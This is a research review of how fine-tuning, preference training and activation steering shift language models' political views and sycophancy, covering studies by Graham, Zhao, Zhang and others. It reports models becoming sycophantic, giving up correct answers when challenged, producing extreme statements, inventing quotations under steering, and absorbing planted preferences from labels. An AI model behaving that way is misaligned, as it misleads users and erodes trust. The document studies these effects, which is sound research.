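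The choice of reference matters even more for Gemma-3 12B, a smaller open model on which Graham and colleagues repeated the experiment. Right-leaning economics shifted it by −0.04 and left-leaning economics by +0.09, which they describe as the same pattern at a smaller size. But balanced economics shifted Gemma by −0.06, further right than the right-leaning answers did, and accurate answers about food safety shifted it by −0.03. The judge's scores therefore don't show that the right-leaning content moved Gemma to the right. The leftward shift is well supported, and looks larger when measured against the balanced model.

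### Two tests without a judge

To remove the judge, Graham and colleagues turned 159 of their questions into a forced choice between a left-coded and a right-coded option. They also gave the models 1,506 survey questions from OpinionQA and read off the probabilities of the answer letters. For each party, they calculated how representative a model's answers were,

$$\text{Rep}_G = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q} d\big(M_q, G_q\big)$$

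where $N$ is the number of questions, $M_q$ is the model's distribution over the options for question $q$, $G_q$ is the distribution among the party's supporters, and $d$ is the distance between the two, from 0 (identical) to 1 (opposite ends of the scale). Subtracting the Republican figure from the Democratic one gives a partisan score that is positive when the model is closer to Democrats. The starting model scored 0.709 − 0.662, or +0.05.

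| Economics training, academic tone | Judge's score, shift | Left-coded options chosen | Partisan score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning | −0.20 | 23% | +0.01 |
| Balanced | −0.05 | 60% | +0.03 |
| Left-leaning | +0.19 | 84% | +0.07 |

The models ranked in the same order on all three tests. Since the training answers were short essays and two of the tests required only a single-letter answer, this is modest evidence that the political shifts transfer across tasks as well as topics.

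The tests agree much less on the size of the shifts. A gap of 61 percentage points in the forced choices corresponds to a gap of 0.06 in the partisan score. This is partly because the partisan score can't exceed the average distance between Democrats' and Republicans' own answers, so even a strongly partisan model would score close to zero where the parties agree. The tests also differ on which training had the larger effect. Measured from the balanced model, left-leaning economics training shifted the judge's score more (0.25 against 0.15), while right-leaning economics training shifted the forced choices more (37 points against 24). Gemma shows the same reversal. Its left shift was twice its right shift by the judge's score, but in the forced choices it moved 18 points right and only 7 points left.

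The survey scores show that right-leaning training moved GPT-4.1 closer to Republicans without changing how close it was to Democrats. After left-leaning training, it was further from Republicans and, if anything, slightly further from Democrats too.

Some of the largest differences were on gun policy, though none of the training answers were about guns. On the 2020 survey about guns, the left-leaning economics model had a partisan score of +0.21 and the right-leaning one −0.03. The model trained on country music scored −0.23, and the one trained on pop and hip-hop scored +0.23. On the survey about race in America, the two economics models scored almost the same, at 0.00 and +0.01.

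That last result seems at odds with the models' free answers. Graham and colleagues asked eight open questions of the form "What do you think about ...?", mostly about ethnic, religious or other social groups, and sampled 20 answers to each. A judge labelled 28% of the right-leaning economics model's answers extreme, including nearly half of those about black people. The starting model and the balanced models gave no extreme answers. The interval around the 28% is wide, from 7% to 48%, because there were only eight questions. Still, someone who read only the survey scores would have concluded that this model's views on race had not changed. The survey mostly asks about policy and experience, so the two tests may measure different things.

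### Amplification

Amplification is the fine-tuned model's shift minus the prompted baseline's shift. The baseline's prompt contained five training examples and an instruction to keep the same style, perspective and values on all topics, not only economics. Including that instruction was a cautious choice, because without it the prompt would have had less effect and amplification would have looked larger.

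| Test questions | Right, fine-tuned | Right, prompted | Left, fine-tuned | Left, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New economics questions | −0.26 | −0.21 | +0.24 | +0.17 |
| Ten other categories, average | −0.21 | −0.01 | +0.21 | +0.15 |

On economics, five right-leaning examples shifted the model about four fifths as far as training on 200 did. On other topics they had almost no effect. On criminal justice, the examples moved the model left by 0.11 in one set of runs, while the fine-tuned model moved right by 0.31, which gives an amplification of −0.42.

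The paper generalises from this that prompting matches fine-tuning inside the training domain but falls short outside it. However, prompting with the left-leaning economics examples produced about 70% of the fine-tuning shift both inside and outside the domain. On topics other than music, prompting with the examples of enjoying all music produced an average shift of 0.16, compared with 0.15 from training on them. Prompting with the classical-music examples produced no shift even on questions about music, where training produced a shift of −0.18. Prompting also does not always show the direction in which training will shift the model, contrary to what Graham and colleagues suggest. On crime, prompting with the classical-music examples moved the model left by 0.19, while training on them moved it slightly right.

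The model's default answers offer a plausible explanation. When the prompt contains answers about taxes and the user asks another question about taxes, the model can continue the pattern. When the user asks about prisons, the examples aren't directly relevant, and the model gives the cautious, slightly left-leaning answer it would have given anyway. Left-leaning examples appear to carry over because they match that default. Fine-tuning changes the parameters that produce the default, so the model is less able to fall back on it. Graham and colleagues add that the gap is largest for outputs that safety training would normally suppress.

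Hunter and colleagues' results fit this account. They compared the side effects of putting eight examples in the prompt with those of training on 50 examples. The correlation between the two patterns of side effects was only 0.16 on the assistant version of Qwen3.5-9B, but 0.67 on the base version, which has had no assistant training and so has weaker defaults. This difference would be expected if the defaults were limiting the prompt's effect. However, the study tested character traits rather than politics, and a correlation compares the pattern of side effects, not their size.

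Another explanation is that the prompt was too weak. When Graham and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to be an economist who emphasises market efficiency, its answers on economics moved further right than the fine-tuned model's, by 0.35 against 0.23. They rejected this as a baseline because, on other topics, the model sounded like an academic without holding the matching views. In a check on another group's experiment, where training had led GPT-4.1 to claim consciousness, the average rate of related claims was 32% after fine-tuning, 27% with examples in the prompt and 82% with a plain instruction to pretend. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) kept the harmful text fixed and found that framing it as demonstrations raised misaligned answers to unrelated questions by about 30 percentage points. Amplification therefore measures the fine-tuned model's distance from one kind of prompt, and doesn't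 show that no prompt could produce the same shift.

### Neutral data weakens one side more

Graham and colleagues also retrained both academic economics models with an equal number of ordinary assistant answers about programming, productivity and how-to questions. The left-leaning model kept about half of its shift (+0.10) and still shifted significantly in all ten categories. The right-leaning model's average shift fell to −0.02 and remained significant only in environment and science.

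They attribute the difference to the starting model's left lean, since dilution would do more to weaken training that works against that lean. The explanation is reasonable, and the prompting results show the same asymmetry. The diluted right-leaning model is no further right than the balanced one, so it may have no ideological shift left. Chen and colleagues' Llama kept a substantial shift when general examples outnumbered political ones by about 50 to 1, but the answers in their political examples were openly partisan.

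### Identity, voice or compliance

Graham and colleagues propose that the model infers a "latent ideological identity" from the training answers and applies it everywhere. The best evidence is the country-music model, which was trained on answers about songs but shifted further on politics than the model trained on right-leaning economics. Its training answers sounded like a recognisable kind of person, and people who talk like that in GPT-4.1's original training text presumably have predictable views on guns.

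The classical-music model does not fit a simple left-right version of this idea. It moved right on personal relationships (−0.19) but left on the environment (+0.08) and on non-Western politics (+0.10). Graham and colleagues explain that a snobbish music professor does not fit neatly into right-wing politics. On their workshop poster, they write that models seem to adopt specific personas instead of becoming purely right-wing, and that they don't yet know the mechanism. The persona account is probably closer to the truth, but as stated it is too flexible, because it would also have fit a shift to the right on the environment. A proper test would require predicting in advance how such a professor would answer in each category, then comparing those predictions with the model's answers.

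Tone affected the results more than it should have if the model had learned only an ideology. The assistant-tone economics answers make the same arguments as the academic ones, but the rightward shift fell from 0.20 to 0.13 and the leftward one from 0.19 to 0.16. Perhaps training on answers in the model's usual voice is less likely to make it adopt a different persona. Tone alone also had a large effect in a separate experiment on food safety, where Graham and colleagues rewrote accurate answers in the voice of a wellness magazine, describing food as pure or compromised. On a scale from scientific (0) to credulous (1), the trained model's answers about health rose by about 0.48, although its training answers contained no false claims. Its answers to the hobby questions that had served as a negative control for politics rose by 0.27 on this scale, so the judge must have scored some differences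 in style as credulity.

Some of the most alarming outputs may reflect compliance rather than ideology. Besides the eight open questions, Graham and colleagues used 85 prompts designed to draw out hard-right views, many of which push the model towards an extreme answer, and scored the responses from 0 to 1 for extremity. The starting model scored 0.09, while the right-leaning and balanced economics models both scored 0.28. On a matching set of hard-left prompts, the right-leaning model scored 0.31 and the starting model 0.11, an increase that a right-wing identity would not explain. Training on academic prose seems to have made GPT-4.1 more likely to argue for whatever the prompt proposed. The open questions are better evidence because the balanced models stayed at zero on them.

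In another test, the models made 160 choices about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork. Right-trained models chose right, clockwise and starboard somewhat more often than the starting model, and left-trained models chose left and anticlockwise more often. The academic right-leaning model picked right over left 49% of the time, up from 44.5% for the starting model, while its left-leaning counterpart did so 36% of the time. Choices between east and west did not change. A conservative persona would not explain a preference for stirring clockwise, so the training must have strengthened some association with the words themselves. A similar association could account for part of the shift on other questions where the options sound left-wing or right-wing.

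Hunter and colleagues tested the persona account more systematically and judged it directionally correct but far from complete. If fine-tuning selected a humanlike character, traits that go together in people should shift together in models, but they did so only loosely. Predictions from human psychology had a correlation of 0.32 with the measured side effects. For example, training a model to be cooperative made it less agreeable and more willing to help with harmful requests.

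### Sports teams

In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Owen Terry tested whether the music results extend to another cultural preference with political associations, support for American sports teams. He trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B on 99 examples in which the model named a team from the South as its favourite, and another on 98 examples with teams from coastal states. He then asked nine preregistered questions, such as how much the model supported gay marriage on a scale from 0 to 9, and recorded the probabilities of the five most likely digits.

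The starting model put at least 95% of the probability on a single digit for eight of the nine questions. Both trained models spread their answers much more widely, and in much the same way. Their answers were more supportive of both gun rights and abortion than the starting model's. If Terry had trained only the southern version, its increased support for gun rights would have looked like a successful prediction, but the coastal version moved in the same direction, so the shift did not confirm the prediction.

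Terry's models did not acquire an ideology, and they may not have acquired opinions either. When he asked them to explain their more extreme ratings, they sometimes gave a coherent defence, but at other times they contradicted the rating, said they had meant another number or produced nonsense. The starting model nearly always gave a straightforward explanation. He suggests that the training may have taught the models to express preferences of any kind, or may have made them less coherent. A control model trained on an unrelated preference, such as favourite colours, could separate these effects from any effect of sport.

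The contrast with the music models probably comes from the answers. Terry's contained only a team name, while those of Graham and colleagues' country-music fan also conveyed a manner and a set of values. But this is a guess, because the experiments used different models and tests.

### Preferences of raters in four countries

Training answers may also reflect the preferences of the people who chose them. Developers often use DPO on pairs of responses that human raters have ranked, and raters in different countries may favour different responses even when the conversation is not about politics. If a model picked up the raters' wider opinions this way, the transfer would be subliminal, meaning that nobody could find it by reading the data.

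A small, unreviewed experiment found no reliable sign that training on neutral conversations moves a model toward public opinion in the raters' country. It trained four copies of a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, each on about 600 pairs from neutral conversations rated by people in one of four countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile or Mexico). It compared each copy's answers to international survey questions with public opinion in all four countries. The American and British copies matched their own country slightly better than the others (by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1), and the Chilean and Mexican copies matched theirs slightly worse. The confidence intervals for these differences all included zero. All four copies were closest to American and British opinion, which suggests that what the model had learned before fine-tuning outweighed the raters' influence.

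A null result from a model of this size, with so few pairs, can't rule out transfer. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) found that preference labels can pass a planted preference, such as a liking for cats or lions, to a model, using up to 10,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning and 30,000 for DPO. A second round of supervised fine-tuning strengthened the effect, but a second round of DPO mostly did not. A planted liking for one animal is a much cleaner signal than the mixed opinions of a country's raters, so it is still unclear whether ordinary human ratings carry enough political information for a model to learn from.

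## Models aligned with Democrats or Republicans, tested on opinions and on advice

Zhao and colleagues used survey answers to train models towards the opinions of Democrats, Republicans and 11 other American groups. Survey answers contain much more political information than human ratings of everyday conversations, which may contain too little for a model to learn from. The researchers then tested the models on new opinion questions and on two tasks whose prompts did not mention politics: giving advice about personal conflicts and answering factual questions.

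### From survey answers to conversations

The dataset was built from OpinionQA's 1,506 survey questions. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, rewrote each question as a user message that raised the subject without giving an opinion or listing the options. It also wrote replies of two to five sentences, meant to argue for each option without hedging. A judge removed replies that hedged or refused, and questions left with no replies for any one option were excluded. Of the remaining 1,330 questions, 1,065 were used for training and 265 for testing.

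In each training pair, the preferred reply argues for the option the group chose most often, and the rejected reply argues for one of the others. For the political groups, Zhao and colleagues kept only the 939 training questions on which the two parties' most common answers differed. With 30 pairs per question, each party had 28,170. The two datasets therefore match in size, subject and style much more closely than the collections of partisan text in earlier experiments.

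Some of the questions ask about respondents' lives rather than their opinions. One asks whether the respondent has cut working hours to balance work and family. The most common answer was "yes" among Democrats and "no" among Republicans, so the Democratic model learned to prefer replies based on "yes".

The split keeps the test questions out of training, but questions on the same topics can remain. Santurkar and colleagues point out in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) that the 15 polls overlap. At least two include questions about guns, so a model tested on one gun question may have trained on another. The opinion test therefore measures transfer to new questions more than transfer to new topics.

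Zhao and colleagues started with Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and two sizes of Qwen-2.5 (3B and 7B). They aligned each of these four models with 13 groups by three methods (prompting, SFT and DPO), giving 156 conditions, 24 of them political. The prompted models received only a line describing the user as, say, a Democrat. To shift towards Democratic opinions, such a model must infer what Democrats think and adjust its answers to suit the user. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* treats this as a form of sycophancy separate from agreeing with an opinion the user has stated.

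### Matching the most common answer

Mode-match is the share of test questions on which the model's preferred option is also the group's most common answer. The model doesn't write anything in this test. For each option $o$, Zhao and colleagues took the replies that argue for it, calculated the average log-probability per token that the model assigned to them, and called the result $s(o)$. They then converted these values into shares:

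$$\hat{p}(o) = \frac{e^{s(o)}}{\sum_{o'} e^{s(o')}}$$

In an invented example, a model is asked whether the government gives people in need too little help, too much or about the right amount. If the three values are −1.20, −1.35 and −1.50, the shares are about 0.38, 0.33 and 0.28, and the model's top answer is "too little". If that is also the most common answer among Democrats, while most Republicans say "too much", the model scores 1 for Democrats and 0 for Republicans. The size of the lead doesn't affect the score, so training could raise the share for "too little" from 0.38 to 0.60 without changing it. On a question where two options were almost level, a very small shift in the shares could alter the score.

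The table gives mode-match for the political groups, averaged over the four starting models from the published values.

| Target group | Starting model | Prompted | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.405 | 0.416 | 0.460 | 0.534 |
| Republicans | 0.349 | 0.382 | 0.391 | 0.417 |

DPO raised the match with Democrats by 0.129 and the match with Republicans by 0.068. The difference is 0.061 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.114), and the gain was larger for Democrats in all four models. The starting models already matched Democrats better than Republicans, and training on equal amounts of data for each party doubled that gap.

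Zhao and colleagues suggest that training against a model's existing left lean is harder than training with it, but they did not test this. The SFT and prompting results complicate that explanation. With SFT, the gains were much closer than with DPO, at 0.055 for Democrats and 0.043 for Republicans, and the prompt helped more with Republicans (0.033 against 0.012). The Democratic advantage therefore appears mostly with DPO. Republicans' answers may also follow a less regular pattern across questions, which would make their answers to new questions harder to infer.

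A score of 0.534 may seem low for a model trained on more than 28,000 pairs. In *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025) had models predict the most common answers of many American groups from the same survey data. Llama-3-8B was right 53.5% of the time before training and 67.7% after supervised fine-tuning. But their models were given the group to represent and the answer options, whereas Zhao and colleagues' trained models had to express their stance without either.

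### Own group against other group

A model could improve its mode-match by moving towards answers that are popular with everyone, without learning anything about its target group. Zhao and colleagues checked for this using questions where two groups' most common answers differ. They compared how often each group's own model picked that group's most common answer with how often a model trained for another group picked it.

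| Method | Own group's model | Other group's model | Gap | Gap, political groups only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.291 | 0.291 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompting | 0.302 | 0.282 | 0.021 | 0.062 |
| SFT | 0.377 | 0.303 | 0.074 | 0.146 |
| DPO | 0.406 | 0.280 | 0.127 | 0.268 |

The first three columns are averages over all the kinds of groups in the study. The starting model's gap is zero by construction because it is compared with itself. If training had only favoured popular answers, both rates would have risen. The other group's model became slightly less likely than the starting model to pick the answer with DPO, but slightly more likely with SFT (0.303 against 0.291), so a small part of SFT's gain may be unrelated to the target group. The political gap under DPO was more than twice the average, which is strong evidence that the models had learned something specific to each party.

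Under DPO, the gap was 0.289 for Democratic answers and 0.246 for Republican ones. These figures are closer together than the gains in mode-match, but we can't tell from them which model moved further. The Democratic figure depends both on how far the Democratic model moved towards Democratic answers and on how far the Republican model moved away from them.

The training and test tasks were nearly the same. GPT-OSS-120B wrote the replies for both in the same style, and the models only had to assign probabilities to them. So far, the experiment shows that a party's position carries over to new questions similar to those used in training.

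### Advice and facts without political cues

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. Earlier research had traced it partly to training on human preferences, and Zhao and colleagues thought that training on data built from one group's favourite opinions would probably increase it. They measured sycophancy in seven ways, using test prompts that didn't mention a political party.

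Three of the measures use posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that eight models excused the writer in 42% of the cases where the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Zhao and colleagues tested the political models on 200 posts with that verdict. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored the replies from 1 to 5 for validation (how strongly a reply affirms the writer), framing (how fully it accepts the writer's account) and indirectness (how much it hedges).

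The other four measures use about 2,000 factual questions. In half of them, the user may hint at an answer before the model gives its own. One measure is the accuracy lost when the hint is misleading, and another is the average change over all hints, including correct ones. In the other half, the user doubts the model's answer. The remaining two measures are how often the model then changes a correct answer to a wrong one and how far overall accuracy falls. The latter is negative when accuracy improves.

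The table again averages the published scores over the four starting models.

| Measure | DPO, Democratic | DPO, Republican | SFT, Democratic | SFT, Republican |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation (1–5) | 2.93 | 2.66 | 2.62 | 2.44 |
| Framing (1–5) | 4.39 | 4.41 | 4.70 | 4.52 |
| Indirectness (1–5) | 3.23 | 3.32 | 1.91 | 1.93 |
| Accuracy lost to misleading hints (points) | 4.3 | 5.7 | 11.2 | 6.5 |
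| Average accuracy change, all hints (points) | 4.2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Correct answers that became wrong (% of questions) | 10.1 | 13.1 | 13.2 | 13.0 |
| Accuracy drop after a challenge (points) | −7.9 | −3.7 | −8.6 | −10.5 |

Both parties' models come from the same starting models, so the difference between them doesn't depend on the starting scores. After DPO, the Democratic version was more validating than the Republican one in all four cases, by 0.12 to 0.36 points. Compared with the starting models, validation fell in all four Republican versions and rose in three of the four Democratic ones. The Democratic versions also gave up fewer correct answers when challenged. Framing and indirectness barely differed between the parties.

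In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues found a related difference when they trained seven models on liberal or conservative participants' ratings of how emotionally aware a reply was. The liberal-trained models scored about five percentage points higher for emotional awareness than the conservative-trained ones. The two groups of models did not differ significantly in toxicity, so the difference did not spread beyond the trait participants had rated. The warmth in Zhao and colleagues' experiment is more surprising and harder to explain, because it came from survey answers rather than ratings of tone.

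Stating the user's party in the prompt produced almost the same difference without any training. The average validation score was 2.75 when the prompt described the user as a Democrat and 2.49 when it described the user as a Republican, a gap of 0.26 compared with DPO's 0.27. The trained models were given no such label, so their gap must come from changed parameters. But its size doesn't prove that they had absorbed a large body of political opinion, since a label alone had about as much effect.

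A higher validation score also need not mean more sycophancy. In *FIGS* (2026), Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues tested an earlier yes-or-no version of the measure on 50 pairs of replies that opened with the same warm sentence. One reply in each pair reached the conclusion the facts supported, and the other endorsed the user regardless. The validation scorer flagged all the replies that followed the facts and 96% of those that endorsed the user. Zhao and colleagues used a five-point scale from *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026), but that scale also defines emotional validation as showing that one understands the other person's feelings. The Democratic models may therefore have been kinder to the writer while judging them just as severely.

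### Shifts that cancel and shifts that depend on the method

A single sycophancy score would have hidden much of this. Suppose that training raises a model's validation by 1.2 standard deviations and lowers its rate of abandoned answers by the same amount. The two shifts average to zero, but their average size, ignoring sign, is 1.2. Over the 156 conditions, the average size across the seven measures was twice the signed average. Zhao and colleagues also considered a hypothetical audit that treats a model as unchanged if its signed average is under a quarter of a standard deviation. It would have passed 9 of the 52 DPO models even though at least one measure in each had shifted by more than one standard deviation.

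The choice between SFT and DPO mattered at least as much as the choice of party. DPO produced a larger gain in mode-match than SFT in 83% of the 52 matched comparisons, including all eight political ones. It also changed the style of the advice less. SFT lowered indirectness in all 52 of its models, by more than a point on average.

The training data may explain why SFT reduces hedging more than DPO does. Every preferred reply argues for a view without hedging, so SFT trains the model not to hedge, whichever party it is aligned with. The rejected replies are just as blunt, so DPO does little to reward bluntness. Zhao and colleagues instead point out that DPO keeps the model close to its starting point, which probably also contributes. SFT also used twice DPO's learning rate, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

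Some differences between the Democratic and Republican versions reversed. After SFT, the Democratic version lost more accuracy to misleading hints than the Republican version in all four models. After DPO, it lost less in all four, although in one case by only 0.05 points. Both methods used the same survey positions, so agreeing with Democrats can't in itself make a model easier or harder to mislead. The validation gap also reversed in the SFT version of Qwen-2.5-3B, which was more validating when trained on Republican answers. Zhao and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of these reversals may come from chance differences between training runs.

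### Two replies that took their party's side

None of the seven measures scores advice as left-wing or right-wing. The only direct evidence that political positions entered the advice is a pair of cases in an appendix.

In the first case, a man left work for five hours because his 92-year-old grandmother was in hospital, and later clashed with his supervisor over his breaks. The Democratic version of OLMo told him he was not the bad guy and suggested that the employer might have staffing problems. The Republican version cited workplace policies and told him he could have handled the situation better. In the second case, a father refused to let his 14-year-old daughter join the school astronomy club. The Democratic version of Llama called him a concerned parent but questioned his reasoning, while the Republican version told him he was not at fault.

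For each case, Zhao and colleagues searched the training data for the reply most similar to the post. The closest match in the first case came from the question about cutting working hours. In the second, it came from a question about whether there is enough emphasis on encouraging girls, to which Democrats most often answered "too little" and Republicans "about right". Each model's output matched the position in its own training data.

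These look like unelicited stances, since neither man asked about labour policy or the education of girls. Zhao and colleagues ranked the 200 posts by the size of the validation gap between the two parties' models, inspected the top ten and printed two, with one starting model's replies for each, chosen for clarity. Examples selected this way can show that such replies occur, but not how often. The typical post may have produced two replies with no political difference.

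The match with the training data is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the political datasets contain only questions on which the parties' most common answers differ. Whichever question the search returned, the two models would have trained on different answers to it. The similarity was only moderate, between 0.37 and 0.43 on a scale where 1 means the comparison model represents both texts with vectors pointing in the same direction. Connecting a survey answer about one's own working hours to a view of an employer's lunch policy takes some interpretation.

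The astronomy case also shows that the validation score is a poor measure of whose side a model takes. The Republican reply, which told the father he was right, scored 1 out of 5, and the Democratic reply, which disagreed with him kindly, scored 3. Zhao and colleagues accept that warmth and judgement are separate, and that a change in judgement may reflect values carried over from training instead of deference to the user. To find out how common such carryover is, researchers could ask raters to guess which party's model wrote each reply in a random sample of the 200 pairs.

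## One internal political direction tested on three tasks

Survey training may have affected the advice in Zhao and colleagues' two cases because opinions and advice use the same part of the model. If many tasks use a single internal feature for left and right, training that shifts this feature would slant the model's output on all of them. In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Tianyi Zhang (2025) looked for such a feature in three open models, steered each model along that feature while it answered, and measured the effect on three tasks.

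The experiment steers the model without fine-tuning it, so the model's parameters don't change and the effect ends when the steering stops. The results can therefore show what one internal feature can do, but not whether political training works through that feature.

### From voting records to a direction

To find the feature, Zhang needed people whose politics were already on a numerical scale. DW-NOMINATE, a standard measure in political science, scores members of Congress from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). It uses their recorded votes on bills, whereas GovTrack's score uses co-sponsorship. A statistical model places each member at a point on a line and gives each bill two points, one for the outcome if it passes and one for the outcome if it fails. Members are more likely to vote for the nearer outcome. For example, a hypothetical member at −0.6 would probably vote for a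 bill whose passage lies at −0.4 and whose failure lies at 0.5, because the distances are 0.2 and 1.1. A computer adjusts all the points until the predictions fit the real votes as well as possible.

In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) asked three models to generate a statement by each of 552 American politicians. They recorded the activity of the models' attention heads just before each statement began. Attention heads are components that gather information from earlier parts of the text. Llama-2-7B has 1,024 of them, and each one outputs a list of numbers, called its activation.

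A linear probe predicts a politician's score from a weighted sum of those numbers. If $x_i$ is one head's activation for politician $i$ and $y_i$ is the politician's DW-NOMINATE score, the probe's weights $\theta$ are the ones that minimise

$$\sum_i \big(y_i - \theta^{T}x_i\big)^2 + \lambda\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions, and the second penalises large weights, which keeps the probe from memorising individual politicians. The weights also define a direction, since moving the activation along $\theta$ raises the predicted score and moving it the other way lowers the score.

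For politicians left out of the probe's training data, predictions from the best head in Llama-2-7B had a rank correlation of 0.854 with the real scores. A more flexible, non-linear probe did about equally well (0.855). Kim and colleagues then had the model write as various news outlets. The average prediction of the 32 best heads had a correlation of 0.80 with independent ratings of the outlets' slant, although the probes' training data included no outlets.

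Party membership accounts for much of the 0.854 figure. With two parties of equal size, a probe that separated politicians by party but ordered them at random within each party would score about 0.75. In a master's thesis of the same title, Zhang (2026) accepts that the direction probably mixes ideology with party and with recognition of particular politicians. Hu, Yang and colleagues argue more broadly in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* that a single political axis can confuse separate concepts, and they use several dimensions instead.

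### Pushing the model while it answers

Zhang trained probes in the same way on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B and chose the heads whose probes predicted best. At every step of an answer, the activation of each chosen head then changed to

$$x + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta$$

where $\sigma$ is the usual spread of that head's activations and $\alpha$ is the strength of the push, negative for liberal and positive for conservative. Suppose that a head outputs only two numbers, (1, 2), and that its probe has the weights (0.3, −0.1). The predicted score is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, slightly right of centre. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 10$, the push adds (1.5, −0.5). The activation becomes (2.5, 1.5) and the predicted score rises to 0.6. The arithmetic guarantees that the prediction will rise. Whether the model's answers also change is what the experiment tests.

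### Labelling, voting and rewriting

For the labelling task, GPT-4o mini wrote 240 one-sentence statements in the names of members of Congress, about topics such as abortion, the border wall and military aid to Ukraine. The steered models judged whether each statement leaned liberal or conservative. Zhang repeated this at seven steering strengths from −30 to 30 and calculated the correlation between the strength and the average label.

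| Model | 8 heads steered | 16 heads | 32 heads | 64 heads | 96 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | −0.98 | −0.99 | −0.97 | −0.72 | −0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 0.43 | −0.55 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −0.67 | 0.35 | −0.99 | −0.91 | −0.81 |

A negative value means that a model pushed to the left calls more statements conservative. The label codes printed in the paper would give the opposite sign, but its text and its diagram for Llama-2 both support this reading. With 32 heads steered, Llama-2 labelled most statements conservative at −30 and most of the same statements liberal at 30. Steering seems to have shifted the point the model treats as the political centre, so that it placed the statements further towards the opposite side.

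Llama-3.1 mostly did the reverse and called more statements liberal when pushed to the left. Zhang suggests that this model uses the same axis for its own position and its perception of bias. A simpler possible explanation is that the push made the word "liberal" more likely, but that can't explain the results for the other two models, which more often used the word for the side opposite the push.

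These correlations measure how closely the relationship follows a straight line, not how large the effect is. Average labels that rose from 0.00 to 0.06 in equal steps would give a perfect correlation. With only seven strengths, a correlation must exceed about 0.75 in absolute value to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and 10 of the 15 do. The paper is unclear about whether leftward and rightward pushes are equally effective. Its introduction describes leftward pushes as less effective on this task, but its results section describes a symmetric reversal.

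The voting task used 40 differently worded questions about whether to vote for Joe Biden or Donald Trump, which the models answered as a liberal or as a conservative. Zhang plots the average votes but doesn't tabulate them. As liberals, all three models chose Biden overwhelmingly, however they were pushed. As a conservative, Llama-3.1 moved in the expected direction, but Llama-2 became more likely to choose Biden when pushed to the right. Qwen's votes stayed roughly the same according to the paper, though Zhang describes a weak and inconsistent shift to the right in the thesis.

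In the rewriting task, Llama-2 had to make the 240 statements politically neutral, and GPT-5 labelled the results on five levels from left to right. The rewrites leaned further left at −30 than with no push, and further right at 30. This task comes closest of the three to testing an unelicited stance, because the slant appears even though the model was told to remove any slant. In the one example Zhang prints, about transgender rights in schools, Llama-2 wrote of a balance between privacy and inclusion when it was not pushed. When pushed left, it added "systemic oppression" and a struggle for justice. When pushed right, it stressed individuals' privacy and then became incoherent.

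Steering has a more consistent effect on a questionnaire. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) steered 256 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B and moved the model's average position on the Political Compass Test in the intended direction under all 11 prompt wordings. The model answers that test by agreeing or disagreeing with views, which is also closer to the statements used to build the probe than voting for one of two named candidates is.

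### Why the votes resisted

Zhang concludes that voting may depend on features other than the left-right direction, such as social identity, and that post-training, in which developers use human judgements to make a model helpful and acceptable, may also keep the votes from changing. Zhang's thesis uses this to explain the difference between liberals and conservatives. Raters reward answers that sound cooperative and socially acceptable, and in American politics those qualities may be associated with mainstream liberal speech. Pushing the model to the right could then trigger a learned correction that ends in a vote for Biden.

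The explanation is possible but untested. Llama-3.1 also had post-training, yet its conservative votes moved as expected. The obvious test would be to compare each model with a version from before post-training, but Zhang did not do this.

For the liberal persona, the prompt is a simpler explanation. A conservative asked how a liberal would vote also says Biden, so a model could move far to the right without changing its answer. Zhang's thesis raises the related possibility that an instruction to answer as a liberal sets the model's internal state so firmly that the push adds little. Running the test with no persona would help separate the effect of the prompt from that of the push.

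Damage to the model might explain why Llama-2's conservative personas shifted towards Biden, which the points above do not. Strengths of ±30 often produced unreadable text in the voting task, so Zhang limited that task to ±20, but lower strengths may also make a model less able to follow its persona. The labelling and rewriting results include ±30, which is a reason to treat their extremes with caution.

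### Wording or position

Steering might have changed the wording of Llama-2's rewrites more than the positions they support. In the printed example, the version steered left and the unsteered version both call for respect for individuals' privacy, and neither backs a particular policy. The clearest difference is the vocabulary, so GPT-5 could have based its labels on word choice.

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, separates the two effects. Tam trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. Given one Republican and one Democratic tweet, the probe placed the Republican one further to the right about 94% of the time. Tam then shifted the model's activations along the probe's direction while the model completed 150 political prompts. The paper describes three kinds of change but doesn't report how often each occurred.

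Pushing the model left or right changed the position taken in some completions. On Medicare for All, a proposal for public health insurance, the model wrote of fairer care when pushed to the left and a "nightmare for taxpayers" when pushed to the right. In other completions, only the style changed. When asked to complete a sentence about repealing Obamacare, the model wrote text opposing repeal in both directions, citing a Democratic senator in one case and medical associations in the other. A third group of completions contained invented evidence, usually made-up quotations attributed to real politicians and commentators on the side the model was pushed toward.

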